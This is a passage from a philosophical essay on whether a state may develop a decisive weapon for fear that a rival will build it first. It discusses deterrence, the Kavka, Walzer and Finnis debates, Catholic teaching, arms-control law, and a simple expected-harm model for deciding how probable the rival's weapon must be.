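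A state that feared a decisive weapon could not rely on terms like these, because its rival would keep the weapon and might break the promise when it mattered most. The submarine is a closer parallel, since navies had strong reasons to keep it. After the First World War, in Pfaff's account, Britain tried and failed to get submarine warfare banned. In 1936 it settled for a rule requiring warships and submarines to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew and passengers before sinking it. Germany and the United States both waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War.

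Weapons expertise can still help with arms control. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably violated a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Livermore's specialists said publicly that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, except for a few that might have exceeded it. But Brown also reports, and rejects, a charge by some Livermore physicists that the weapons laboratories had obstructed a complete test ban, partly by designing weapons that needed further tests. A government that builds a weapon in order to ban it should probably not put the weapon's builders in charge of the ban.

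Anyone who insists on being first must therefore aim to win a war with the weapon, or believe that the rival could exploit a lead almost at once. If the aim is a defence or a ban, premise 5 is harder to establish, because a smaller research programme might be enough.

### Attacking the rival's project

A government that accepts premises 1 to 3 could respond by attacking the rival's laboratories before the weapon is ready. This would be preventive war if the two countries were at peace, and it needs a different justification. Pfaff understands just cause as a response to an act of aggression, and a rival working in its own laboratories has not yet attacked anyone. Building a weapon at home is not an attack either, so it does not need a just cause in this sense. A government can therefore consistently accept the build-first argument and reject preventive war.

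The difference disappears if a peacetime government builds the weapon to win before the rival finishes its own. It can then carry out that plan only by attacking the rival or threatening to, which is preventive war with a more powerful weapon. A government that rules out preventive war should also give up this reason for building. It can still appeal to deterrence, defence or a ban.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

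This excuse sounds like premise 2, but people who offer it usually mean that their own choice makes no difference. The build-first argument depends on the choice making a great difference, because building denies the rival a monopoly it might otherwise have. If building changed nothing, premise 4 would be false. "Better us than them" also differs from the build-first argument, because it assumes that only one side will end up with the weapon, whereas deterrence can work when both have it.

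The excuse comes more naturally from an individual. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, the British philosopher Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that if he refuses, someone else will do it. Few people would take this excuse seriously from a hired killer or a gas-chamber overseer. But Glover thinks it is hard to refute, especially for people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences.

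Glover finds the common reply "What if everyone acted that way?" unhelpful. If the question covers only scientists whom an equally able person would replace, the answer is the same as for one scientist. If it leaves out what other people will do, it can lead to terrible decisions. A state in a balance of terror might conclude that it should disarm because it would be good if every state did, but it might be destroyed if it disarmed alone.

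Glover puts more weight on side effects. The scientist might do something more useful elsewhere, while the other applicants may not care whether their research is useful. Taking the job would make the work a little more respectable among colleagues who know him, and refusing on principle would make it a little less so. Refusing would also let him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Working every day on something he disapproves of may also damage his honesty and self-respect. Small influences can reinforce one another, in what Glover calls a spiral. His examples are elections and currencies, but it seems plausible that one refusal in a laboratory could make the next more likely. Even so, an obscure scientist with a large family and hardly any chance of other work might do better to accept.

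A scientist might also say that his part in a huge project is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry as before, and it would be absurd to say that nobody had harmed them. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm. By the same reasoning, each of the thousands of people on a bomb project is partly responsible for what the bomb does, including any catastrophe it prevents.

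Some people would refuse to take part whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person takes no part in lies even if lies come to dominate the world. Glover admires people who live this way but doubts the principle, because others may suffer for their refusal. His doubt applies more strongly to a government than to a scientist, because a government that refuses to build puts its citizens at risk, and they may not share its scruples. A scientist who refuses may harm only himself if someone else takes his job.

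### Forge's case against weapons research

A design can last much longer than the emergency that justified it. Forge bases a case against weapons research on this point in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*. Such research produces plans and know-how that other people can reuse for purposes the researcher would never have accepted. Mikhail Kalashnikov said he invented the AK-47 rifle to protect his country's interests, but sixty years later it distressed him to see people use it on peaceful victims. The implosion design that Manhattan Project scientists worked out is now part of thermonuclear weapons.

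Forge argues that people who knowingly equip others to do harm also act wrongly, unless that harm is justified. A researcher therefore can't excuse her work by saying that nobody gets hurt in her laboratory. Nor can she avoid the problem by working only on defensive weapons, because he denies that any weapon is inherently defensive. A missile shield can protect a country against a first strike, but it can also protect an aggressor from the few missiles its victim has left after one. A precise bomb can spare the hospital next to a bridge, but it also makes the hospital easier to hit. Countries may also use weapons built for deterrence in other ways. Forge's example is the American cruise missiles that had helped to deter the Warsaw Pact, which the United States later rearmed and used in the Gulf Wars.

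In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge (2004) still allowed exceptions, but only with a "strong assurance" that the results would serve as a just means in a just cause. In the Kalashnikov essay he suggests how scientists might get that assurance. They would do weapons research only when their country faced an immediate threat of aggression, hold the patents jointly, license the work to the state until the threat had passed, and see that any remaining weapons were destroyed. He later gave up these exceptions because, he argued, designers cannot know how others will use their weapons.

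He admits that the scheme may sound utopian, but it also fails to achieve its own aim. Destroying the weapons would leave the designs, which were his original worry. A government at war is unlikely to let a patent stop it. Scientists who wait for an immediate threat will probably start too late.

The worry about lasting designs is still serious, and how much it counts against building depends on premise 2. If the rival will produce the same design anyway, a second team adds less to the danger, though it may improve the design and it gives the weapon to another state. If the rival is making no progress, the team that succeeds is responsible for the weapon's existence, and the later harms count much more heavily against building it.

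### The cost of refusing

Forge describes a hard case for his own view. A nuclear scientist lives in a country that a large nuclear power has branded a rogue state. If she refuses to work on a deterrent, her country may face invasion or a nuclear first strike. If she agrees, she may help its regime survive and later attack its neighbours with her weapons. Forge is right to treat this as a real dilemma, because people may die whichever she chooses.

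Brown therefore thinks the research has to continue. He thinks the solutions to the nuclear problem will have to be political and social, and that technology can "buy time" until people reach them. If the laboratories stopped, he would expect the world to become less stable and a policy that had worked for 43 years to weaken. He counts each year without a major war between the superpowers as further evidence that deterrence works.

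It is rather weak evidence, since the years might have been just as quiet if neither side had wanted a war, or if both had been lucky. Brown was also defending his own profession. He was writing when both superpowers already had large arsenals, so his argument supports maintaining a deterrent more than introducing a new weapon.

He is right, however, that refusing to build also has consequences, and this is a problem for Forge's demand for assurance. Nobody can assure the citizens of a threatened country that the rival will use its monopoly justly. The government has to compare the risks of building and refusing. If uncertainty about later use were enough to rule out building, uncertainty about the rival could equally rule out refusing, and the government would have no permissible choice.

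The main dispute is over premise 6. Forge can grant that the weapon is feasible and the rival dangerous, but he objects that the harms of building it include every later misuse of the design, which nobody can estimate or control. His claim that no weapon is inherently defensive also counts against premise 4, because a state that builds to deter may end up with a weapon for aggression. Brown relies on premise 4 because he thinks deterrence has worked, and on premise 5 because the political solutions have not arrived. Pfaff shares the worry that makers lose control of their technologies, but thinks that controls planned in advance can reduce the harm enough to make building permissible. Glover in many cases rejects the excuse that someone else will do it, but this does not refute any of the six premises.

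If a government has good evidence that a hostile rival is about to gain a monopoly on the weapon, it is too much to ask the government for strong assurance that the weapon will be used justly before it builds. The demand is more reasonable when the government has little more than a suspicion, because not building would then probably do its citizens little harm, while building may create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

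## Why permission to develop is not permission to use

Pfaff thinks the danger of a German atomic bomb could make it necessary for the Allies to build one first. He doesn't think the danger changed whether anyone could rightly use the bomb, because a weapon is just as indiscriminate when an enemy plans to acquire it.

Developing an atomic bomb can be permissible even if using it is not, because these are different acts. Dropping the bomb on a city kills people who threaten nobody, and they have a right not to be killed intentionally even if their own government started the war. Developing the bomb creates a risk that someone will use it, but the government can still choose not to. A reason may justify risking an act without justifying the act itself. For example, a police force may arm its officers knowing that one of them might someday murder someone, even though that murder would be wrong.

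A government that develops a weapon can possess it and threaten others with it before using it, and each of these steps brings use closer. It would need years to misuse work that is still in the laboratory, but could misuse missiles on alert within minutes.

### What deterrence requires its owner to intend

If a weapon protects its owner only by deterrence, the owner has to threaten to use it. A sincere threat means the owner intends to do something wrong if the occasion arises. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the American philosopher Kavka (1978) examines what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows would be wrong. Kavka finds this principle, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Kant, Bentham and Sidgwick, who disagreed about much else.

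Ordinary judgments support it. If a man plans a murder and fails only because the victim has a heart attack first, he seems as bad as a man who carries out his plan. Someone who abandons such a plan seems to have corrected a fault. Making the intention conditional does not seem to excuse it. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult deserves no credit when the neighbour happens to stay polite.

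Applied to nuclear weapons, the principle implies that deterrence is wrong even if nobody ever fires a missile, because deterrence requires the intention to destroy a city in retaliation, and doing so would be wrong. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny argued this way in the 1960s. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, calls this argument the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence, and probably the most widely accepted. He rejects it, although he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence. If Kenny is right, a state can't justify building a city-destroying weapon by saying that it only wants to deter. It would need another purpose, such as developing a defence or bargaining for a ban.

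Kavka's counterexample is a nation whose rival could destroy it, or blackmail its way to world domination. Only a threat of nuclear retaliation will reliably stop the rival, and the nation fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. It also knows that retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people. Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and defines it by four conditions, which the defender must reasonably and correctly believe to hold:

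1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. This intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the threatened response would both do very great harm, and the response would do roughly as much as the offence, or less.
4. If the offence occurred, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to respond as threatened.

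Kavka adds the moral assumption that when a very great deal is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results. He limits this assumption to acts that prevent great harm and serious injustice and carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. The limits are meant to make it acceptable even to people who think killing the innocent is always wrong. Forming the intention to retaliate meets these conditions but retaliating does not, so the nation is right to intend something it would be wrong to do.

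Kavka explains this odd result by pointing out that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects the rival, and if it works, the nation never has occasion to act on it. The nation may have no desire to retaliate. The man with the rude neighbour is different because he isn't trying to save anyone. Kavka concludes that Kenny's argument is inconclusive at best. This seems right, because the principle is plausible for ordinary intentions but doesn't account for the main effect of deterrent ones.

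But even with this permission, a rational and good person could not sincerely intend to retaliate, because she would know that she would have conclusive reasons not to. She would first have to make herself worse, for instance by coming to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Alternatively, she could hand control to people eager to punish the offence, or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

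States do something similar whenever they train crews to fire on command, even if this sounds far-fetched for a person. Doyle (2010), in *Reviving Nuclear Ethics*, reports that Cold War critics objected to deterrence partly because it requires officials to plan the destruction of whole cities, and to act on the plans if deterrence fails, while citizens endorse the policy or at least cooperate with it. A government that builds a weapon to deter therefore also builds an organisation that is ready to do what nobody may do. Such an organisation can be hard to give up. Kavka points out that someone who already has the corrupt intention might even be wrong to reform, if reforming would invite the attack.

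David Gauthier argued that if a state has good reason to intend to retaliate, it may also have good reason to carry out that intention. That could turn permission to threaten into permission to retaliate. But retaliation cannot prevent an attack that has already happened, and the people it would kill are as innocent as they were before the attack. David Lewis sided with Kavka on this in *Devil's Bargains*, but praised Gauthier for recognising that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical.

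### A lasting emergency

Michael Walzer defended nuclear deterrence in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) without denying that the threat is immoral. He thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition. A state can't defend itself against an enemy willing to use the bomb, so it can only threaten to respond in kind. Walzer called this a bad way of coping and doubted that sovereign and suspicious states had another practical one, but he thought they had a duty to look for one.

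Critics of deterrence, using an image from the theologian Paul Ramsey, compared it to preventing traffic accidents by tying babies to the front bumpers of cars. Doyle mentions a version in which feuding clans keep the peace by aiming rifles at each other's children. Walzer answered that the people deterrence threatens are not captive and can live ordinary lives. That is true, and it makes deterrence much less cruel than the bumper scheme, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint that both schemes use innocent people to control someone else's behaviour.

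The larger problem with Walzer's defence is that the risk accumulates the longer deterrence continues. Kavka's assumption allows only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that deterrence will fail and the owner will retaliate, the chance that this happens at least once in fifty years is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. But a threat that is defensible as a stopgap may not be defensible permanently, so a government that relies on Walzer's argument has to keep trying to end the emergency.

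Walzer's argument, like Brown's defence of the weapons laboratories, supports keeping a deterrent more than it supports inventing one. A state that builds the bomb when nobody has it may create the condition Walzer regretted.

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected nuclear deterrence in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that the Western deterrent included threats to destroy Soviet cities, that maintaining these threats involved intending to kill innocent people in some circumstances, and that such an intention is always wrong. They also denied that anyone could weigh nuclear war against Soviet domination on a common scale. If they were right, this undermines any defence of deterrence based on its consequences. They concluded that the West should give up its deterrent at once, even if the Soviet Union kept its own, and they accepted that Soviet domination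 might follow.

Kavka concedes in a footnote that he cannot refute this position. His assumption is compatible with absolute prohibitions on acts, but someone who also prohibits intending those acts can avoid his paradox. The dispute is over whether an intention can be wrong solely because of the intended act, whatever the intention prevents. It is hard to believe that such an intention is always wrong, even when it would probably save millions of people and the act would probably never happen. Finnis and his co-authors also ask a great deal of citizens who may not share their view and would have to live under the rival's rule. But deterrence imposes a risk on the other side's civilians, who have not agreed to it either.

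### Bluffs, military targets and prototypes

A state could avoid the wrongful intention by bluffing. Kavka thinks bluffing will usually be promising and that real cases of his special situation are therefore rare, although he notes that many writers on nuclear strategy believe only a sincere threat works. British practice comes close to making a bluff possible. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling missile submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. Nobody else knows what the letters say, so a prime minister could order them not to retaliate, and a spy would find it very hard to learn this.

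Even if the leader is bluffing, the submarine crews are not. Finnis and his co-authors argued that deterrence is the act of a whole nation, so a leader's private reservations do not make it innocent. The leader still asks subordinates to be ready to kill civilians. The submarines also stay in service after the leader who was bluffing leaves office.

Perhaps the owner of a finished arsenal doesn't need to decide whether to retaliate, because a rival who sees the weapons will worry about retaliation anyway. This seems plausible for a few bombs in a warehouse, but less so for missiles on alert with cities already assigned to them, because somebody made those plans in order to follow them.

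Another option is to threaten only military targets. Doyle describes a Cold War argument, associated with Ramsey, that limited nuclear strikes on enemy forces could satisfy discrimination and proportionality. Opponents replied that even limited use would escalate to catastrophe. The underlying disagreement was about whether nuclear weapons differ from other weapons in kind or only in strength, and Doyle thinks the view that they differ in kind had mostly won by 1968. Walzer also objected that Ramsey expected the strikes to deter largely because they would kill great numbers of civilians as well, and that if the deterrent depends on those deaths, they are no longer a mere side effect.

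A state could also stop at a design or a prototype. Without an arsenal to threaten anyone with, it would need no intention to retaliate. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but did not build an arsenal for more than a decade. Stopping early can make sense if the aim is to bargain, or if the rival would need years to exploit its lead. But a prototype protects nobody from a rival who could strike within weeks, and it may tempt the rival to destroy the laboratory. If the state instead relies on a warning that it would finish the weapon in a crisis, it faces the same question about threats, though with more time to consider it.

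### Catholic teaching on deterrence

Over several decades, Catholic teaching has become steadily less tolerant of nuclear deterrence. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the US bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". They were following Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations a year earlier that deterrence based on balance might still be morally acceptable as a step towards progressive disarmament. The bishops accepted it only for preventing others from using nuclear weapons, and they opposed the pursuit of superiority. They also ruled out any intention to attack civilian populations, which left them open to the objection that the deterrent they accepted depended on that intention.

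In November 2017, Pope Francis condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and their possession, and in Hiroshima two years later he called possession immoral. Angelus News' *Archbishop Wester* reports that John Wester, the archbishop of Santa Fe in New Mexico, called Francis's condemnation "a huge, huge statement" that went further than other popes had.

Francis may have judged that the old condition had failed because the nuclear powers were no longer disarming, in which case possession might become tolerable again during a serious effort to disarm. Or he may have thought that possession is wrong in itself. His reasoning in 2017 included the risk of accidental detonation, which suggests that he was at least partly concerned with consequences. An accident does not require an intention to kill anyone, so this reason applies equally to a state that is bluffing.

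The present pope, Leo XIV, has continued the criticism. In *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2025), he wrote that nuclear deterrence rests on irrational relations between nations, built on fear and domination instead of law, justice and trust. In May 2026 he told reporters that the Church had for years spoken out against "all nuclear weapons", according to The Tablet's *Church against ‘all nuclear weapons’ says Leo after latest Trump claims* (2026). He rejected the belief that deterrence is indispensable for security in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* the same month.

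Leo repeated the point to President Emmanuel Macron in Paris in September 2026. According to Infobae's *León XIV alerta sobre el riesgo de la proliferación de armas nucleares* (2026), he said that the belief that possessing nuclear weapons guarantees security is mistaken and feeds a new arms race. Someone could accept this and still deny that possession is immoral in itself, but nothing in these statements suggests that Leo wants to restore the acceptance of 1983.

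In Paris he also quoted a passage from John XXIII calling for all peoples to disarm simultaneously under mutual and effective guarantees. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez demanded more, since they would have had one side disarm alone. Anews' *Pope Leo XIV urges world to break ‘ideological and economic chains’* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Leo called for an end to the arms race while reaffirming the right of governments to legitimate defence. He also warned that technology developed for defence can be used offensively. A call for simultaneous disarmament leaves open how a government may defend itself while its rival refuses to disarm.

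### Answering for what others do

Forge holds that people who knowingly equip others to do harm can act wrongly themselves. Developers often reply that another person's free choice removes their own responsibility, but it does not always do so. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a man in a murderous rage shares responsibility for the shooting, even though the man pulls the trigger. A supplier's responsibility depends on how far she could foresee the result and whether she had a good enough reason to take the risk.

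Kavka distinguishes two kinds of risk. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger might kill someone by accident, while a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang might become someone who kills deliberately. A government that develops a decisive weapon takes both risks, since the weapon might go off by accident and the government might later become willing to use it.

That later government may also consist of different people. Franklin Roosevelt approved the American atomic programme, but he died before the bomb was ready, and the decision whether to use it passed to Harry Truman. A leader who builds a weapon only to deter cannot bind her successors to that purpose. She can keep the arsenal small, require several people to approve any launch, or promise never to strike first, but a successor can reverse most of these measures. She therefore has to consider both whether she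 would use the weapon wrongly and whether the governments likely to control it after her would, including some that she would never have trusted with it.

Developers can lose control of the design as well. Pfaff notes that the bans on chemical weapons held in Europe during the Second World War, but that the weapons killed thousands in the Iran–Iraq War. In the early 1980s China apparently gave Pakistan plans for a nuclear bomb, and the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan later sold a copy to Libya, which handed it over when it abandoned its weapons programme. Although the Chinese designers of the 1960s could hardly have predicted Libya's part, they could have predicted that other governments would want the plans.

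It seems fair to hold developers responsible for the kinds of misuse they had reason to expect, even if they could not have predicted the details. This does not make them as guilty as the person who attacks a city. They may have been right to build the weapon, if the danger they averted was great enough and they took reasonable precautions. Governments bear more of this responsibility than most scientists because they control budgets, security and policy. A scientist who will have no say later should find out what the weapon is for before she joins, because that may be her last chance to influence its use.

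### Where the law draws the line

International law treats development and use differently depending on the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. Its main article does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans development, possession, use and military preparations for use. Under either treaty, a government cannot defend a weapons programme by saying that it only wants to deter a rival. It may still work on protection, such as vaccines and gas masks.

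This exception allows purely defensive research, but it also makes cheating easier, since research on a defence can look much like research on a weapon. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

For new weapons in general, the main rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Pfaff cites the article to support his claim that states may not acquire weapons that are evil in themselves. But the article requires a review, not an end to development. A state might conclude that it could almost never lawfully use a weapon and still develop it, unless another rule prohibited that. The state also conducts the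 review itself and does not have to publish the result. Even so, the article requires the state to consider whether use would be lawful while it is still developing the weapon.

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It did not rule on whether states may develop or possess them, because the General Assembly had asked only about threat and use. The Court found that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president cast the deciding vote. Some judges voted against it because they wanted a complete prohibition.

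Much like Kenny, the Court reasoned that if using force in a given case would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. But it declined to rule on deterrence. The exception it left open resembles supreme emergency, and a government that believes its rival will soon have a decisive weapon will readily claim that its survival is at stake. The judges unanimously held that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

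The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. No state with nuclear weapons has joined. The Holy See (2026) urged all remaining states to join, although Angelus News quotes Leo XIV as calling the treaty "largely symbolic" without the major nuclear powers.

| Treaty or ruling | Development | Possession | Threat | Use |
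|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Ban | Ban | No express rule | Ban under the 1925 Geneva Protocol |
| Article 36, 1977 | Legal review | Legal review before the state acquires or adopts the weapon | No rule | Other rules decide |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Ban | Ban | No express rule | Ban |
| Advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, 1996 | No ruling | No ruling | Generally unlawful; undecided if a state's survival is at stake | The same |
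| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |

Most states are also parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows five of them to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids the others from making or acquiring any. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Doyle argues that the ban on new nuclear states loses legitimacy when the existing ones disregard that promise. A state without the bomb can then complain that its rivals rely on a deterrent they forbid it to have.

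Such a state can also withdraw lawfully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The treaties banning biological, chemical and nuclear weapons have similar clauses, but the 2017 nuclear ban requires twelve months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends.

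## How sure one must be that the rival is building it

A government that waits for proof that its rival is building a decisive weapon may not get that proof until the weapon is finished, but if it acts on a rumour, it may start building when the rival is not. The build-first argument requires that the rival will "probably" get the weapon, but the probability needed depends on what is at stake and can be well below 50%.

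### Reasonable mistakes

An act can be permissible relative to the evidence but not relative to the facts, which include what nobody knew at the time. This happens when a careful person makes a mistake. Signing the 1939 letter, for example, may have been permissible relative to the evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives an example from Jeff McMahan. A homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin rings her doorbell to ask for a phone, and she aims her shotgun at him, mistaking him for the murderer. She may not shoot relative to the facts, because the man threatens nobody, but she may relative to her evidence.

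Philosophers disagree about whether her mistake would make shooting justified, and so not wrong, or only excused, meaning wrong but not blameworthy. On the usual view, which Renée Jørgensen Bolinger describes in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2021), a defender who makes this mistake wrongs the innocent person, however carefully she weighed the evidence. But that judgement can be made only once the mistake is known. A government deciding whether to start a weapons programme has only its current evidence, so a reasonable fear can justify starting in the evidence-relative sense. If the fear proves false, the government can still offer it as an excuse.

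McMahan thinks that people like the homeowner take a moral gamble, and that if it goes wrong and somebody has to suffer, it is fairer for the gambler to suffer than her victim, even if she is not to blame. Critics reply that gambles are normally optional. If the homeowner's evidence was that the man had come to murder her child, she was arguably required to shoot, and it seems unfair that she should lose her own protection by doing so. A government that owes its citizens security is in a similar position. But a milder version of McMahan's idea survives this reply. A state that built a weapon because it wrongly believed its rival was building one has put other countries at risk needlessly. It's fair to expect it to do more than others to reduce the risk, for instance by being the first to offer to give the weapon up.

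In *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms*, Bolinger (2017) argues that a rule for self-defence has to balance the defender's security against other people's claim to live without fear of being harmed by mistake. She sees reason to favour a rule that permits mistaken defence when the evidence made it highly likely that defence was needed. Few governments could get evidence that strong about the work in a rival's laboratories. But a homeowner who fires in self-defence would kill someone, while a new weapons programme only creates risks, so a lower standard might be enough.

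### A simple model

A small calculation with invented figures illustrates how low the standard could go. Let *p* be the chance that the rival gets the weapon, and assume that the deciding state's choice does not affect *p*. Let *L* be the harm if only the rival has the weapon, *l* the harm if both states have it, and *h* the harm risked if only the deciding state has it.

| | Rival gets the weapon | Rival does not |
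|---|---|---|
| State builds | *l* = 20 | *h* = 10 |
| State does not build | *L* = 100 | 0 |

If the state builds, the expected harm is *pl* + (1 − *p*)*h*. If it does not, the expected harm is *pL*. Building therefore does better when

*p* > *h* / (*L* − *l* + *h*).

With these figures the threshold is 10/90, or about 11%. A government that put the chance of a rival bomb at one in eight should build, even though there would probably be no rival bomb.

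The threshold moves a good deal when the harms change.

| *L* | *l* | *h* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 11% |

A higher *h* means the weapon is more dangerous in the hands of the deciding state, perhaps because its security is poor or a later government might use the weapon. "Probably", meaning more likely than not, is the right standard only if this danger is as great as the harm that building would prevent, *L* − *l*.

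A very large *L* lowers the threshold. Someone who thinks the rival's monopoly would end civilisation might set *L* at a million. The threshold would then be about one in 100,000, so a rumour would be enough to justify building.

This reasoning usually goes wrong by raising only *L*. A weapon that could do so much harm in the rival's hands could also do enormous harm in a war between two owners, or through an accident at home. If all three harms rise together, as in the last row of the table, the threshold stays at 11%. The calculation must also include remote dangers on both sides. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the state's own weapon would cause the million-unit catastrophe, *h* rises from 10 to 110 and the threshold rises about elevenfold. Nobody can tell from intelligence reports whether the chance of a rival weapon is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

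A government therefore could not apply the 11% as a standard of proof to every weapon. Seth Lazar makes a related point about killing in *In Dubious Battle*. He rejects the view that people may kill once they are certain enough that the conditions for doing so are met, and instead treats killing under uncertainty as part of a wider theory of decisions. On military targets, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) doubt in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the law's demand for certainty amounts to one fixed threshold, and they treat formulas as aids to judgement rather than as mechanical rules.

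### What the model leaves out

The model multiplies every harm by its probability, including harms that somebody intends. Patrick Tomlin, whose *Violence in Proportion* (2025) deals partly with proportionality under uncertainty, objects to discounting intended harms this way. Suppose a man tries to stop someone from slapping him by shooting to kill, with a pistol so inaccurate that it hits once in a thousand shots. He expects the noise will probably end the attack anyway. Multiplying the death by one in a thousand may make the shot look proportionate. But he is trying to kill someone to avoid a slap, and the poor odds don't seem to make that acceptable.

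If a state builds a bomb in order to drop it on a city, the deaths should therefore count in full, even if the plan will probably never go ahead. The state can reasonably weigh accidents, theft and copying by their likelihood, because nobody building the weapon intends them. Deterrence is harder to classify, because the state intends to kill civilians only if the rival attacks. If Tomlin's objection covers conditional intentions, it also threatens Kavka's defence of deterrence, which relies on the chance of retaliation being small.

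People who think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences will want more than a change of weights. For them, an absolute ban on intending to kill civilians rules out certain plans at any value of *p*.

The model also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. The citizens of the state that builds the weapon get most of the protection, while people in the rival country and in neutral ones bear much of the risk without being asked. If harms to these people should count double for that reason, and all of *h* fell on them, the threshold would rise from 11% to 20%.

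The estimate of *p* may also be too high. A government that watches ten possible rivals will hear most about the one that looks most alarming, and its analysts have probably overestimated that rival's progress. The people who supply the estimates may also want money for their own programme, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. A cautious government should therefore want its estimate to exceed the threshold by some margin, especially if the estimate depends on a single source.

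The model cannot show that building the weapon is necessary, because it considers only two options and leaves out defences, sabotage and talks. It also assumes that the state will finish its weapon in time, and it holds *p* fixed, although a rival that learns of the programme may start one of its own.

### Checking before starting, and checking again

The same figures show why a government should investigate before deciding. If *p* is 30%, building at once leaves an expected harm of 13. Finding out for certain whether the rival is building, and building only if it is, would reduce this to 6. If *p* is 5%, not building is the better choice without further information and leaves an expected harm of 5, which certainty would reduce to 1. Good information reduces expected harm most when *p* is close to the threshold.

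Work on the ethics of war supports a duty to investigate. Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, argues that military institutions must, whenever possible, improve a commander's ability to predict the goods and harms of a planned action. His argument concerns proportionality in the conduct of war, where a commander may have very little time. A government considering a weapons programme usually has months or years, and its decision affects far more people, so its duty to investigate should be at least as strong.

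But investigations rarely produce certainty, and a government that keeps investigating may fall behind. It can avoid some of this danger by doing research in the meantime. Research alone protects nobody, but it keeps the option of building open and creates much less risk than an arsenal. If *h* is only 1 at this stage, the threshold is about 1%, compared with 11% for *h* = 10. Evidence that is far too weak to justify production may therefore be enough to justify research.

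The government therefore also has to estimate *p* again as the programme grows, and should treat a failed search as evidence. Suppose *p* starts at 30%, and a search that would find a real programme 80% of the time, and never produces false alarms, finds nothing. *p* then falls to about 8%, which is below the threshold of 11%. If the search would have found a real programme only 20% of the time, *p* falls only to about 26%. A report that analysts found nothing is therefore of little use unless it explains how hard they looked, and where.

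The reasons for starting a programme can stop applying, so a government can't keep relying on its original evidence without checking whether it still holds. The homeowner may have been right to raise her gun, but if she recognises the twin before firing, she has to lower it. Weapons programmes are harder to stop, because thousands of people's jobs and reputations come to depend on them, and so much of the money has been spent that finishing looks cheap. But most of the moral harm may still lie ahead, because an unfinished bomb can't be dropped. It would help if the government decided before starting what evidence would make it stop, and had people outside the programme look for that evidence.

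### The missile gap

The United States had a chance to do this in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American rockets failed in June and December. On 7 November a panel advising President Eisenhower delivered the Gaither Report, which warned that the Soviet Union was gaining a dangerous lead and urged a large increase in American missiles. The supposed lead became known as the missile gap.

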